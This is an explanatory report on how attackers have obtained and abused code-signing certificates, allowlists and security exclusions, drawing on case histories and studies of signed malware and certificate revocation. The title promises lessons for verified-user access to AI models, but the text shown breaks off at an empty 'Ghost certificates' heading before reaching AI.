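# How attackers have abused allowlists, code signing and trusted exceptions, and what this predicts for verified-user access to AI models

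## What are allowlists, code signatures and trusted exceptions?

An allowlist, called a "whitelist" in older documents, is a list of programs, addresses, senders or users that a security control lets through. It is the most familiar kind of trusted exception, which is any rule that exempts something from a check others must pass. For example, a company may tell its antivirus software to skip a folder, a mail filter may let a known partner's messages straight in, and Windows shows a milder prompt for a program that carries an identified publisher's digital signature. Attackers have put a good deal of effort into gaining trusted status because they then face fewer checks. This history is also relevant to AI models, because some AI companies now relax a model's safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, an arrangement known as verified-user access.

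### Why security products make exceptions

On a large network, even a small error rate in detection creates a lot of work. If a company's antivirus software examines 1,000,000 harmless files a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. If ten malicious files arrive on the same day and the software catches them all, 1,000 of the 1,010 alarms are still false, and staff have to investigate each one or get used to ignoring them. A detector ten times as accurate would still raise 100 false alarms. The easy way to reduce that number is to exempt the few programs that cause most of them.

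Scanning also takes time. Microsoft's *Exclusions overview*, a guide for administrators of its Defender security products, lists heavy processor use and slow-loading applications among the problems that may lead an administrator to add an exclusion. Microsoft also builds some exclusions into Defender, for certain operating-system files and for common server roles.

Some legitimate work looks like an attack. Microsoft Defender has rules against behaviour common among intruders, such as running a script that downloads and launches other files, but Microsoft acknowledges that legitimate applications sometimes do the same. System administrators install software on other people's machines and run commands remotely, as intruders try to do. Professional security testers imitate intruders with the owner's permission. A control that blocked all of this would stop people from doing their jobs.

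In its guide, Microsoft warns that an exclusion "creates a protection gap" and advises administrators to find the root cause of a problem before adding one. Often they can send the file to Microsoft for analysis or suppress the alert instead. Suppression hides a known nuisance from the alert list but, unlike an exclusion, doesn't stop the check from happening.

### How code signing works

Code signing gives security software a better basis for an exception than a file's name or location. A cryptographic signature attached to a program shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper by staff of the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, describes three roles. The developer writes the code, the signer controls the signing key, and the verifier,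 often part of the operating system, checks the signature. The developer and the signer may be the same firm.

The signer first generates a key pair, which is two mathematically linked keys. The signer uses the private key to make signatures and has to keep it secret. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, and it is safe to share because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.

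Next comes the identity check. The signer sends the public key to a certificate authority (CA), a company that checks a publisher's identity and issues its certificate. The minimum standard for that check is in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the industry rulebook for CAs. For an ordinary certificate in an organisation's name, the CA must verify:

- the organisation's legal identity and its address, through a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit or a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant;
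- that the person making the request has the authority to make it;
- that person's own identity, if the organisation is less than three years old.

An extended-validation certificate costs more and also requires the CA to establish that the applicant has a physical place of business and does business. Since June 2023, the same rules have required CAs to ensure that publishers keep their private keys in a hardware module, a tamper-resistant device built to hold keys. CAs can meet all of these requirements without examining the publisher's programs.

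If the applicant passes, the CA issues a signing certificate, a document that links the publisher's name to the public half of its signing key. The CA signs this document with its own private key so others can check where it came from. Certificates expire, and those issued since March 2026 may last at most 460 days.

To sign a program, the publisher's signing software first computes a hash of it, a short string of digits that changes if the code changes. The software then applies the publisher's private key to the hash to produce the signature, which is distributed with the program and the certificate.

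Programs tend to outlive certificates. A website can replace an expired certificate in one place, while a signed program may already sit on computers all over the world. Publishers can therefore send the signature to a timestamp authority, a separate service that adds the time and a signature of its own. A computer can then accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even years after the certificate has run out. (Timestamps also complicate revocation, the CA's published notice that a certificate is no longer to be trusted from a stated date.)

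In the last step, the user's computer checks the signature. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) describes the checks in Microsoft's specification for Authenticode, the Windows signature format. Windows traces the publisher's certificate to the CA that signed it, and from there to a root certificate that the computer already trusts. It checks that the publisher's certificate is meant for signing code, that no certificate in the chain is on the computer's list of distrusted ones, and that either every certificate in the chain is still in date or the signature has a timestamp. Then it computes the program's hash and compares it with the one the publisher signed. If the code has changed, the hashes differ and the check fails. The specification also includes an optional check for whether the CA has revoked the certificate, which software often performs.

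At the time, Windows did not run these checks on every program. By default, it checked an ordinary application before running it if the file had come over a network or needed administrator rights.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed a program and that the program has not changed since, but not that it is safe. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* states that Authenticode "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, a certificate identifies a publisher, not a particular piece of software. The rules do forbid certificate authorities (CAs) to issue certificates for signing "suspect code", which includes malware (software written to do harm) and programs with serious vulnerabilities. But a CA judges the applicant, usually before it could have seen what the applicant will sign.

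No one else necessarily examines the software either. Cooper and colleagues explain that the maker of an operating system does not vet ordinary applications from independent developers, so the user or an administrator may have to decide whether to trust a developer. In an app store, by contrast, the operator generally vets each app to some degree and then signs it with a key the store controls, so the signature does reflect some examination of the app itself.

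Signing offers accountability instead of inspection. Microsoft's introduction compares a signature to the brand name on boxed software and rests on the premise that publishers who can be held responsible are less likely to distribute harmful code. That premise is reasonable for a firm with a reputation to lose, but it fails when the name on the certificate leads to the wrong person or to nobody. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026) that Windows gives malware signed with a trusted CA's certificate the same verification result as legitimate software, and shows the user the same notice about a verified developer.

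### Drivers, application control, reputation and exclusions

Signatures matter most for drivers. A driver is software that lets the operating system communicate with a device such as a printer or graphics card. Microsoft's *What is a driver?* adds that some drivers serve no device and exist to reach protected data in the core of the system. Many drivers run in kernel mode, with the same processor privileges as the operating system's core, while ordinary applications run in the more restricted user mode. A flaw in a kernel-mode driver can therefore expose the whole machine, so 64-bit versions of Windows have refused to load unsigned drivers since Windows Vista. Operating system makers often approve and sign drivers themselves instead of leaving that to each hardware firm.

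Application control lets only listed programs run, whereas antivirus software blocks what it recognises as bad and permits everything else. In the NIST publication *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) judge that application control can be significantly more effective than conventional antivirus software against unknown malware. Application control can block a malicious program that nobody has seen before because the program is not on the list.

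The hard part is deciding how to describe a program on the list, and every option has a cost.

| What the list records | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File name or folder | Rarely needs updating | A harmful file can have the same name or sit in the same folder |
| Publisher's signature | Still works after an update | Also admits the publisher's old versions with known flaws |
| Hash of the file | Identifies one exact file | Needs a new entry after every update |

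Sedgewick and colleagues recommend combining signatures with hashes, and warn that the upkeep can be a significant burden. Many products greatly reduce this work by letting administrators name trusted updaters, programs whose new files are added to the allowlist automatically. However, anyone who controls a trusted updater can also add files to the list.

A reputation system relies on a track record instead of the list used in application control. Microsoft says that SmartScreen, the Windows feature that screens downloaded files, considers the records of both the publisher and the exact file. A new program can set off a warning even if its signature is valid, until enough people have downloaded it without signs of harm. Microsoft gives no exact threshold but mentions several weeks and hundreds of clean installations. An extended-validation certificate, which requires a stricter identity check,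 used to bring a good reputation by default, but publishers that pay for one now still have to build up a record.

A scanning exclusion is an instruction to antivirus software to skip a file, a type of file, a folder or a running program. Microsoft says that on a home computer, an exclusion affects only Defender's real-time scanning, so a scheduled scan may still examine the file. But in Defender's business products, a single exclusion can apply to several protections. A folder exclusion is especially broad because it covers everything in the folder, including files added long after the administrator created the exclusion.

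### The four routes of abuse

All these arrangements accept a verified name, a familiar tool, a label or possession of a key in place of direct examination. Attackers can exploit this substitution in four ways.

| Route | What the attacker does | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Takes over a key, account or build system (the computers that turn source code into finished programs) belonging to an honest holder | The assumption that only the rightful holder can use the credential |
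| False identity | Passes the identity check as an invented or impersonated person or firm | The identity check itself |
| Misused trusted tool | Uses something genuine that is flawed, or turns it to harm | The inference from a known origin to a safe use |
| Copied label | Imitates a mark of trust, such as a scanner's name, that nobody verifies | Recognition by appearance |

Stolen credentials and false identities are easy to confuse because both can leave an innocent firm's name on malware. An attacker who takes a firm's existing key has stolen a credential. The CA checked the right firm and made no error, and Microsoft's *Managing the Digital Signature or Code Signing Keys* warns that code signed this way appears to come from the legitimate publisher. An attacker who poses as the firm to get a new certificate has used a false identity, and in that case the CA's check failed.

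Zhao and colleagues sort abused signatures in a similar way, into five types. The first three involve stolen keys, certificates obtained under a real party's identity, and certificates obtained under an invented one. The fourth is signatures that are malformed or do not match the program, often because someone copied them from other software. The fifth is certificates from authorities that Windows does not trust. Windows normally catches the last two types and reports an unknown developer. A copied signature fails because it does not match the new program's hash, so copying one helps an attacker mainly where a control reads the signature without verifying it.

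Their scheme has no category for trusted tools that attackers misuse, and could hardly have one, because it classifies malicious files by how they came to be signed. A driver with a flaw, or an administration program used by an attacker, is a legitimate file with a legitimate signature. A better identity check would not have kept it out, because the certificate names its real publisher. Storing keys in hardware is an equally narrow remedy. It makes private keys harder to steal but doesn't stop attackers from getting a certificate for a firm that never existed.

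## How have attackers obtained valid signatures for malware?

Attackers get valid signatures for malware by using stolen credentials or false identities. The famous cases are nearly all thefts. Since 2017, though, researchers have documented a steady trade in certificates that sellers got from CAs by deception, and this trade may now account for more signed malware than theft does. Nobody has good figures for the split. In the largest study so far, researchers could not tell how attackers had obtained 95% of the CA-issued certificates found on malware.

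### Stuxnet, Bit9, SolarWinds and NVIDIA

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, built to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), from the security firm Symantec, gives a dated timeline. The earliest version Symantec saw, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed a driver with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip firm. A security company reported the worm almost five months later, on 17 June, and the CA, VeriSign, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day, according to ESET's *Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries* (2010), another security company found a Stuxnet driver whose signature named JMicron, a second Taiwanese hardware firm. VeriSign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July.

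JMicron had signed its own genuine drivers with the same certificate, according to ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010). That pointed to theft, because an impostor who had deceived the CA would have held a separate certificate. Explanations of how the thieves got the keys were guesses. JMicron and Realtek had offices in the same science park, and Falliere and colleagues thought that someone might have physically entered both premises. *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, published on Securelist by the security firm Kaspersky, raised the possibility of an insider or of malware that steals keys. Because the attackers had both firms' keys, revoking Realtek's certificate did nothing about a driver signed in JMicron's name. Expiry did not help much either. Realtek's certificate expired in June 2010, yet Windows showed no warning when the drivers were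 installed, according to an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

Bit9 sold allowlisting software that trusted Bit9 itself by default, so a customer's computer would run anything with Bit9's signature (KrebsOnSecurity, 2013). Intruders broke into the company in July 2012 and reached machines on which it had neglected to install its own product. There they gained the use of a signing key that Bit9 had not actively used since January 2012. The key's certificate was still valid, and an employee had started a virtual machine that held it.

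KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013) dated two of the malicious files to that same July. Bit9 learned of the breach on 29 January 2013, more than six months later, and only because an outsider told the company. By then the intruders had signed about 33 files and attacked three customers. According to Silicon UK's *Bit9 To Share Data On Certificate Hack*, Bit9's software let the malware through and other security tools caught it. "This wasn't a campaign against us, it was a campaign using us," said Harry Sverdlove, Bit9's technology chief. He added that the attackers came to Bit9 because they could not get at its customers directly. That account makes Bit9's product look good, but it fits the choice of target, because every customer's allowlist trusted Bit9 as a publisher.

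In 2020, intruders at the US company SolarWinds planted malicious code in its network-management software, Orion, before the company signed it, so they did not need to steal a signing key. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it out as an ordinary update. The operation stayed hidden until December of that year. The signature correctly named SolarWinds as the publisher, and nobody had changed the code since signing.

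Attackers had already used this approach in 2012, when they compromised one of Adobe's build servers and used it to produce malicious files with Adobe's signature, according to *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012), a post on the blog of the security firm F-Secure. In a case closer to SolarWinds, malware called Induc, found in 2009, infected the tools that some programmers used to build software, so publishers unknowingly signed and shipped it. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) found Induc on 93,016 computers in data from Symantec's customers, of which only 180 were programmers' machines with the affected tools. Keeping the signing key in hardware does not prevent this kind of attack, because the publisher's own process signs the malware.

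*P-Wave of Malicious Code Signing* (Sawabe, Hayashi and Koike, 2024) notes that the extortion group LAPSUS$ stole signing certificates from the chip designer NVIDIA in 2022, and that malware signed with them soon appeared. The group had leaked the stolen files online, so anyone who downloaded them could sign malware, whereas Stuxnet's keys seem to have served one operation. The certificates had already expired, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them under an exception for older certificates.

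### Early counts of signed malware

Famous cases are a poor guide to how common each method is. In an early count in 2015, Kotzias and colleagues examined 356,931 files from malware collections dating from 2006 to early 2015 and found that 142,513 were signed. Most of the signed files were potentially unwanted programs, such as adware, which users dislike but which do less harm than malware. Malware made up only 5% to 12% of the signed files, depending on how the researchers classified them.

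Certificate authorities (CAs) issued the certificates on 99.8% of the signed unwanted programs but only 37% of the signed malware. Kotzias and colleagues inferred that identity checks somewhat hindered malware makers but not adware firms. One adware business obtained 97 certificates from five CAs through 40 companies in six countries.

Kim and colleagues studied how attackers had obtained the certificates on malware, excluding programs that were merely unwanted. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus engines flagged it. From 153,853 signed files, they identified 325 pieces of malware, of which 189 were properly signed, with 111 different certificates. The oldest dated from 2003, well before Stuxnet.

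To sort the certificates, they reasoned from what else each one had signed. A thief and an honest owner both use a stolen key, so its signature should turn up on harmless programs as well as on malware. A fraudster who obtained a certificate for malware has no obvious reason to sign anything harmless. Where a certificate had signed only malware, the researchers looked for the named company in business directories. If they found it, they treated the case as impersonation, and if not, as a shell company. By this method:

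- 72 certificates had stolen keys;
- 3 belonged to publishers whose machines Induc had infected;
- 22 were in the names of impersonated firms or people;
- 5 were in the names of shell companies.

That leaves nine unassigned. The researchers also wrote to 23 of the publishers whose keys they thought had been stolen. Eight replied, all confirming that the certificate was theirs, and five had not known about the abuse. One said that every developer at the firm had access to the machines that stored the keys.

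Roughly two thirds of the certificates in Kim and colleagues' sample were stolen. Microsoft's undated article *Be a real security pro* instead describes theft as relatively rare after Stuxnet and states that most signed malware used certificates bought from a CA. The two sources may disagree because they counted different things as malware. Adware firms almost always bought their certificates from CAs, so a count that includes some adware would have a much higher share of purchased certificates. The difference could also come from Kim and colleagues' sorting rule, which treats any certificate used to sign both malware and harmless programs as stolen. Under that rule, a fraudster's own certificate would count as stolen if the fraudster had signed some harmless programs with it first.

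### The trade in new certificates

By 2017, SmartScreen's reliance on track records had made brand-new certificates less useful to fraudsters, so sellers had begun to build up a record by signing harmless software. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), which shares three authors with the 2017 study, therefore dropped the earlier test and studied the certificate market directly.

Researchers searched 28 forums and dozens of other sites and found four main sellers of code-signing certificates. All four said that their certificates were newly issued by certificate authorities rather than stolen, and that they sold each one to a single buyer. An ordinary certificate generally cost $350 to $500. One seller charged $400, or $800 for a certificate that already had a good SmartScreen reputation. Extended-validation certificates cost $1,600 to $3,000, and the buyer received the hardware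 token by post.

These prices give a rough idea of how much the identity checks hindered the sellers. In 2015, Kotzias and colleagues found that CAs charged honest customers $172 (Comodo) and $299 (Thawte) for a one-year certificate. Two years later, one underground seller asked $350 and $500 for the same brands. If the prices are comparable, a false identity added only about $200 to the price. The stricter check for extended validation made those certificates several times more expensive, but sellers still offered them.

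The same seller opened an online shop in August 2017 that displayed its remaining stock. Kozák and colleagues recorded the stock level every five minutes for 104 days and counted 41 sales, worth $16,150. That is a small sum by the standards of organised crime, and it covers only one shop. But a single certificate can sign any number of files, so the buyers could have signed a lot of malware.

The sellers had an obvious motive to claim that their certificates were fresh, so the claim needed checking. Kozák and colleagues collected 14,221 pieces of validly signed malware from 2017, signed with 1,163 certificates. For the 603 certificates that had signed at least one timestamped file, they measured how soon after issue the abuse began. Thieves might steal a certificate at any point in its life, whereas someone who bought one for malware would be expected to use it at once. In the largest group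 of related malware, around 60% of the abused certificates had been used to sign malware within a month of issue. Abuse was less concentrated in the period soon after issue outside that group, which suggests that other attackers still used stolen certificates.

The researchers could link the shop to particular malware in only a handful of cases. Five certificates in their collection matched the shop's stock by CA and country, and the CA had issued all five on days when the shop restocked. Each certificate named a young British company, some only about a month old, and few of them were mainly software businesses. The researchers could not tell whether the seller had set up the companies or was impersonating them.

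Sawabe and colleagues found a different pattern a few years later in more than 300 malicious installation packages from February 2023 to April 2024. The packages carried 34 signer names, all belonging to real registered companies at least three years old. Sawabe and colleagues thought it much more likely that attackers had impersonated these companies than that they had set up shell companies, because some of the companies had working websites and setting up dozens of firms years in advance would have been a lot of trouble. They also doubted that the certificates were stolen, because the certificates resembled one another too closely, and one CA had issued 22 of the 34.

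Sawabe and colleagues point out that impersonating a firm at least three years old avoids the extra check on the applicant's own identity. This would explain why such young companies appear in the 2017 data but not in theirs, though five certificates from one shop are too few to establish a trend.

### What the largest study could classify

The 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues is far larger. It combined 6.9 million files from VirusShare, a public malware collection, with 3.8 million signed programs from a security company. Of the VirusShare files, 176,968 were signed Windows programs. The researchers kept only files that at least three antivirus engines flagged, whereas Kim and colleagues had required 20, and this left 3,216,113 files. They classed a file as unwanted if at least half of a chosen set of engines described it as adware or something similar, and treated the remaining 1,330,838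 as malware. The company supplied more than nine-tenths of the signed files, so the results mostly reflect what it collected through its software and its data exchanges with other firms.

The researchers first used Microsoft's verification tool to pick out signatures that were malformed or did not match the file, and then certificates from authorities that Windows does not trust. For the remaining certificates, which came from public CAs, they relied on the reasons that CAs publish when they revoke a certificate. If the CA gave "key compromise" as the reason, they recorded a stolen key. If it gave "privilege withdrawn", they inferred that the attacker had deceived the CA, and looked for the company in OpenCorporates, a large database of registered firms. They recorded a listed company as a stolen identity and an unlisted one as a fake. Finally, they extended these labels to other certificates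 with the same public key or nearly the same name.

| How the malware came to be signed | Malware files | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | 1,092,762 | 15,539 |
| Certificate from an untrusted authority | 9,872 | 7,989 |
| Public CA: stolen key | 7,010 | 238 |
| Public CA: stolen identity | 2,933 | 184 |
| Public CA: fake identity | 1,071 | 114 |
| Public CA: unspecified | 217,469 | 11,261 |

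(Some files carry two signatures and so appear in more than one row. Without the double counting, 228,206 malware files had certificates from public CAs.)

About 82% of the signed malware had an invalid signature. Windows normally catches invalid signatures, but they can still help malware evade antivirus software. In 2017, Kim and colleagues had found that 34 antivirus products missed at least some known ransomware once it carried a copied, invalid signature. Those products apparently gave signatures some credit without properly verifying them.

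Of the 11,797 certificates from public CAs, only 536 have a specific type. For the other 11,261, the CA had usually either not revoked the certificate or given no informative reason for revoking it. There are several reasons not to calculate shares from the 536, which would give 44% stolen keys and 56% false identities.

The 536 are not a random sample, because the method could classify a certificate only if a CA had revoked it and explained why, or if it resembled such a certificate. Kim and colleagues had found that CAs were less likely to revoke stolen certificates than fraudulently obtained ones, so the method probably misses many thefts. It can also overcount them, because Kotzias and colleagues noticed in 2015 that CAs often gave "key compromise" as the reason even when the certificate's owner was the one abusing it. CAs have become more forthcoming since then, but nobody has audited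 their reasons.

Even the order of the types is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues added 287 of the 536 labels in the final step, by matching names and keys. Without those, 79 stolen keys remain, against 119 stolen identities and 51 fakes, so stolen keys no longer come first. The researchers tested the matching step by hiding most of the known labels and predicting them from the rest, and every prediction matched the hidden label. This shows that related certificates tend to get the same label from CAs, but not whether that label is correct.

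The method can also confuse stolen and fake identities. It will count a properly registered shell company as a stolen identity because the company appears in OpenCorporates, and it will count a real firm as fake if the database doesn't list it. When Zhao and colleagues checked 50 companies by hand, the database covered about 90% of them.

They also report that malware with certificates from public CAs increased fourfold between 2010–2016 and 2017–2023. Part of this may be real, but 78% of all their malware dates from after 2017, so much of the increase could come from how they gathered the files.

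### How applicants get certificates by deception

The findings on applicants' conduct are more useful than the shares because a CA could look for the habits they describe. For example, the most common countries among certificates on harmless software are the United States, China and Germany. Among stolen identities they are the United Kingdom, Slovenia and Denmark, and among fake ones Russia, Armenia and Vietnam. Armenia ranks only 85th for harmless software and Vietnam 48th.

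Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how CAs check applicants. CAs usually use government registers and commercial company databases, which are less reliable in some countries than in others. An applicant can therefore choose the country with the weakest records, and the resulting certificate works on Windows computers everywhere.

This is plausible, though the numbers behind the rankings are small. The ranking for fake identities may also be skewed, because the researchers called an identity fake when they could not find the company in OpenCorporates. If the database covers Armenian firms poorly, genuine ones will be counted as fake. The United Kingdom probably tops the list of stolen identities because its company register is public and easy to search. Kozák and colleagues suggested that impostors might be taking real firms' details from it. A CA can use such a register to confirm that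 a company exists, but not that the applicant works there.

Applicants who deceived a CA also preferred short certificates. One-year certificates made up 84.22% of those obtained by deception, compared with 29.25% of those on harmless software. The applicants were probably saving money. DigiCert, for example, charged $539 for one year and $1,536 for three, and an attacker who expects to lose a certificate as soon as someone detects the malware has little use for the extra years. A short certificate has already lost most of its value as a warning sign, because the 460-day limit now forces honest publishers to buy short ones too.

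Attackers cause CAs the most trouble by holding many certificates at once. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that shared a public key or had very similar names, using GPT-4 to judge whether two names referred to the same holder. This analysis included adware and covered 23,252 certificates, 59% of which belonged to a holder with more than one. About a quarter had names that differed only slightly from the name on another certificate, such as by a different abbreviation for "limited company", a moved comma, or a lookalike letter.

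Much of this is innocent. Publishers renew their certificates, sometimes with the same key, and a firm's name may appear in slightly different forms. The largest groups came mainly from adware. One had 784 certificates under 337 names, while the largest malware group had 21.

In a smaller case, in June 2021, antivirus engines detected malware signed with a certificate from the CA Sectigo. Sectigo revoked the two earliest certificates in that group of certificates, but the attacker then obtained 16 more from it under fake identities. Industry rules already required CAs to track applicants who had signed malicious code and refuse them new certificates, but a list of banned names does little to stop an applicant who uses a new name. The researchers found 315 groups in which a CA had revoked some of the certificates while others stayed valid.

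### How long signed malware goes undetected

Zhao and colleagues also measured the time between the signing of a piece of malware and its first detection on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. The average was 51 days overall, 66 for stolen keys, 39 for fake identities and 25 for stolen identities.

The longer delay for stolen keys makes sense, because a thief who signs with an established publisher's key benefits from that publisher's good record, and a security company can't block the certificate without also blocking the publisher's real software. The owners often seemed not to notice the theft, since in 78% of cases the certificate was still used to sign harmless programs afterwards.

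These are averages, so a few files that stayed hidden for years could raise them considerably. They also leave out malware that nobody has detected yet, so the true delays are probably longer. They cover only the small minority of certificates with a known type. Some delays are well above the average. Stuxnet's first signed driver went unreported for 143 days, and Bit9 took about 200 days to learn of its breach.

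A count that starts when the malware is signed also misses an earlier chance to catch the abuse. Sawabe and colleagues found that some certificates had been used to sign harmless, well-known programs before they were used on malware, and that someone had uploaded those signed programs to an online scanning service. They concluded that sellers were testing the certificates. The gap between test and attack ranged from under two days to about seven months.

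The researchers watched the accounts that uploaded these tests and identified three certificates they had not yet seen in an attack. All three appeared on malware in April 2024. Ten new certificates appeared in the attacks they followed that month. Accounts the researchers already knew had uploaded test files signed with four of the ten, which could have given a CA between 79 and 125 days' warning. This method would have missed the other six.

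## Does revoking an abused certificate stop the harm?

Revocation stops only part of the harm. It can make Windows reject malware it accepted the day before, but only if the CA learns of the abuse, sets an early enough revocation date and gets the notice to users' computers. In the 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, CAs had revoked fewer than one in five of the certificates found on malware. Even a successful revocation withdraws only one certificate, and the person who abused it can apply for another.

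### How a computer learns of a revocation

CAs announce revocations in two ways. The older one is the revocation list, a signed file that gives the serial number of each revoked certificate, the date from which it is no longer valid and sometimes the reason. A computer downloads the whole list and looks for the certificate it is checking. The newer one is an online status check, in which the computer queries the CA's server about a single certificate. Certificates normally contain the addresses for both.

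A revocation can take days to reach the computers that check certificates. The early 2024 version of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Code Signing* requires a certificate authority to reissue its list of revoked certificates at least every seven days. If the authority also offers online status checks, it must update that status information at least every four days.

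A CA that serves websites can usually drop a revoked certificate from its revocation records once it expires, because browsers reject expired certificates anyway. But with software, a timestamp proves when someone signed a program, so the signature can stay valid after the certificate expires, even on malware. Only revocation can invalidate that signature, so CAs have to keep revocation records for code-signing certificates available long after the certificates expire.

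Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found in *The Broken Shield* that CAs did not always manage this. They collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and monitored the CAs' revocation lists and servers during 2017. Of the certificates, 788 gave no address for either a list or a server, and 13 lists were unreachable throughout. CAs also added 278 certificates to their lists and later removed them. One CA explained that a flaw in its system had been deleting certificates from its list when they expired, which would have done little harm for website certificates.

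These gaps matter because Windows accepted a program when it could not check whether the certificate was still valid. Industry rules said software should treat such a program as unsigned, but computers are often offline, and following the rule would have produced many warnings about legitimate programs. In 19 cases, the CA's list showed a certificate as revoked while its online service reported it as valid. Windows checked the online service first and accepted malware signed with those certificates.

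### Choosing the date

A CA can give a revocation an effective date earlier than the day it publishes the revocation. Suppose a CA issues a certificate to an honest software firm on 1 January. A thief copies the firm's key and signs malware on 10 March. The CA finds out at the end of March and has to choose an effective date. The table shows what happens to four timestamped files, one of which is malware that nobody has discovered yet.

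| File and signing date | Revoked from 1 April | Revoked from 10 March | Revoked from 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest release, 1 February | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Undiscovered malware, 20 February | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Known malware, 10 March | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Honest release, 20 March | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

Revoking from 1 April stops the thief from making new valid signatures but leaves the existing malware valid. Revoking from 1 January stops all of the malware but also invalidates every honest release, so the firm's customers would see warnings about an unknown publisher on programs that nobody had tampered with. Revoking from 10 March, as a compromise, leaves the undiscovered malware valid and still invalidates the honest release of 20 March.

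A hard revocation is backdated to the day the certificate was issued or earlier, and a soft revocation uses a later date. When a key is stolen, often no date separates the benign files from the malware, because 77.78% of the stolen certificates in the study by Zhao and colleagues were still being used to sign benign files. Any date early enough to invalidate the malware will then also invalidate some of the owner's releases, and the number grows the longer the theft goes unnoticed.

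Certificates issued to false identities are easier to deal with because no honest publisher depends on them, so hard revocation is the obvious choice. CAs used it for about 96.5% of the revoked certificates the researchers put in this category.

Backdating also conflicts with the general internet standard for revocation lists. The CA/Browser Forum's *2023-03-23 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2023) record this objection but call backdating "an important tool for code signing". The Forum's rules make an explicit exception because some software treats the date on the list as the day the certificate stopped being trustworthy. Under these rules, CAs are to backdate where appropriate and, for a stolen key, aim for the date of the earliest suspected compromise.

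CAs have often chosen revocation dates badly. Of the 5,410 revoked certificates that Kim and colleagues found in their 2018 study, 82.8% had a soft revocation. In 132 cases the effective date fell after the certificate had already expired, so the revocation could not affect any properly timestamped file. In the 2020 dissertation *Understanding Adversary Behavior and Security Threats in Public Key Infrastructures*, Kim attributed such failures to the inherent difficulty of choosing a date and to CAs' misunderstanding of how code signing works, and the dates set after expiry look like the result of misunderstanding.

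In the 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware. For 322 of them (23.78%), the revocation's effective date was later than the earliest malware, so 2,792 malicious files stayed valid.

That error rate understates how often CAs erred when they chose a revocation date partway through a certificate's life. In 941 of the 1,354 cases the CA used hard revocation, which cannot produce this error, so all 322 mistakes were among the other 413. In those cases, CAs picked too late a date almost four times out of five. Some of these mistakes may be clear only in hindsight, since the earliest malware may have been discovered after the CA chose the date. But CAs can't rule out such later discoveries, which is a good reason to prefer hard revocation when the malware is dangerous.

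### How long revocation takes

A revocation list gives the date a revocation takes effect but not the day the CA added the entry. To measure delays, Kim and colleagues downloaded the lists every day from 16 April to 10 September 2017 and recorded each new entry. They could match 254 of the newly revoked certificates to files on VirusTotal, which gave them the date when malware signed with each one was first detected.

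On average, CAs published the revocation 171.4 days after that detection. The median was 38 days, so a minority of very slow cases raised the average a lot. The slowest took 1,553 days, more than four years.

Even 38 days is well over the seven that industry rules generally allowed at the time. But those seven days began when somebody alerted the CA, and the researchers could not tell when that happened. A CA might have acted promptly on a report that arrived months late. The sample also leaves out abused certificates that no CA had revoked by September 2017, so these delays understate how long signed malware could remain valid.

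Members of the CA/Browser Forum (2023) later voted for stricter requirements. Since 15 April 2024, a CA has had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that someone has stolen its key, or reasonable assurance that someone has used the certificate to sign malware. The CA may wait longer if a software supplier, such as an operating system maker, asks for a delay because immediate revocation could do widespread damage.

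A shorter deadline helps only with abuse that the CA knows about. To estimate how much goes unseen, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose a biologist catches and marks 100 fish, releases them, and later catches 80, of which 20 have marks. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, which must be around 400. In general, the estimate is

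N = (n₁ × n₂) / p

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and p is the number that appear in both.

The researchers measured the overlap between data from Symantec's customers and data from VirusTotal. From this, they estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates were in use on malware, depending on the week. On average, the estimate was 2.74 times the number found in the two sources combined. It is probably too low, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and reduces the estimate.

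### How much signed malware stays valid

By the time of the 2026 study, CAs had revoked 2,072 (17.56%) of the 11,797 certificates that Zhao and colleagues found on malware. In the 2017 study, CAs had revoked 27 of the 111 certificates (24.32%).

This doesn't show that CAs have become worse at revocation, because with only 111 certificates, chance alone could move the earlier figure by about eight percentage points in either direction. Most of the effective revocations in the newer data concern recently issued certificates, especially those from after 2019, which suggests that CAs have improved. The main gap is in revoking old certificates. One issued in July 2013 had been used to sign 2,089 pieces of malware and had not been revoked.

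The researchers also ran the malware through Microsoft's own verification tool, including its revocation checks. Of the 228,206 files signed with certificates from public CAs, 91,346 still passed. Late revocation dates can explain at most 2,792 of these. Nearly all the rest presumably passed because the CA had not revoked the certificate, so missing revocations let through far more malware than badly dated ones.

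Malware that passes this test can still be detected. Antivirus engines had flagged every file in the study, and a good antivirus product might well block such a file. The valid signature removes the warning about an unknown publisher and helps the malware get past any product that is more lenient towards signed files.

### Ghost certificates

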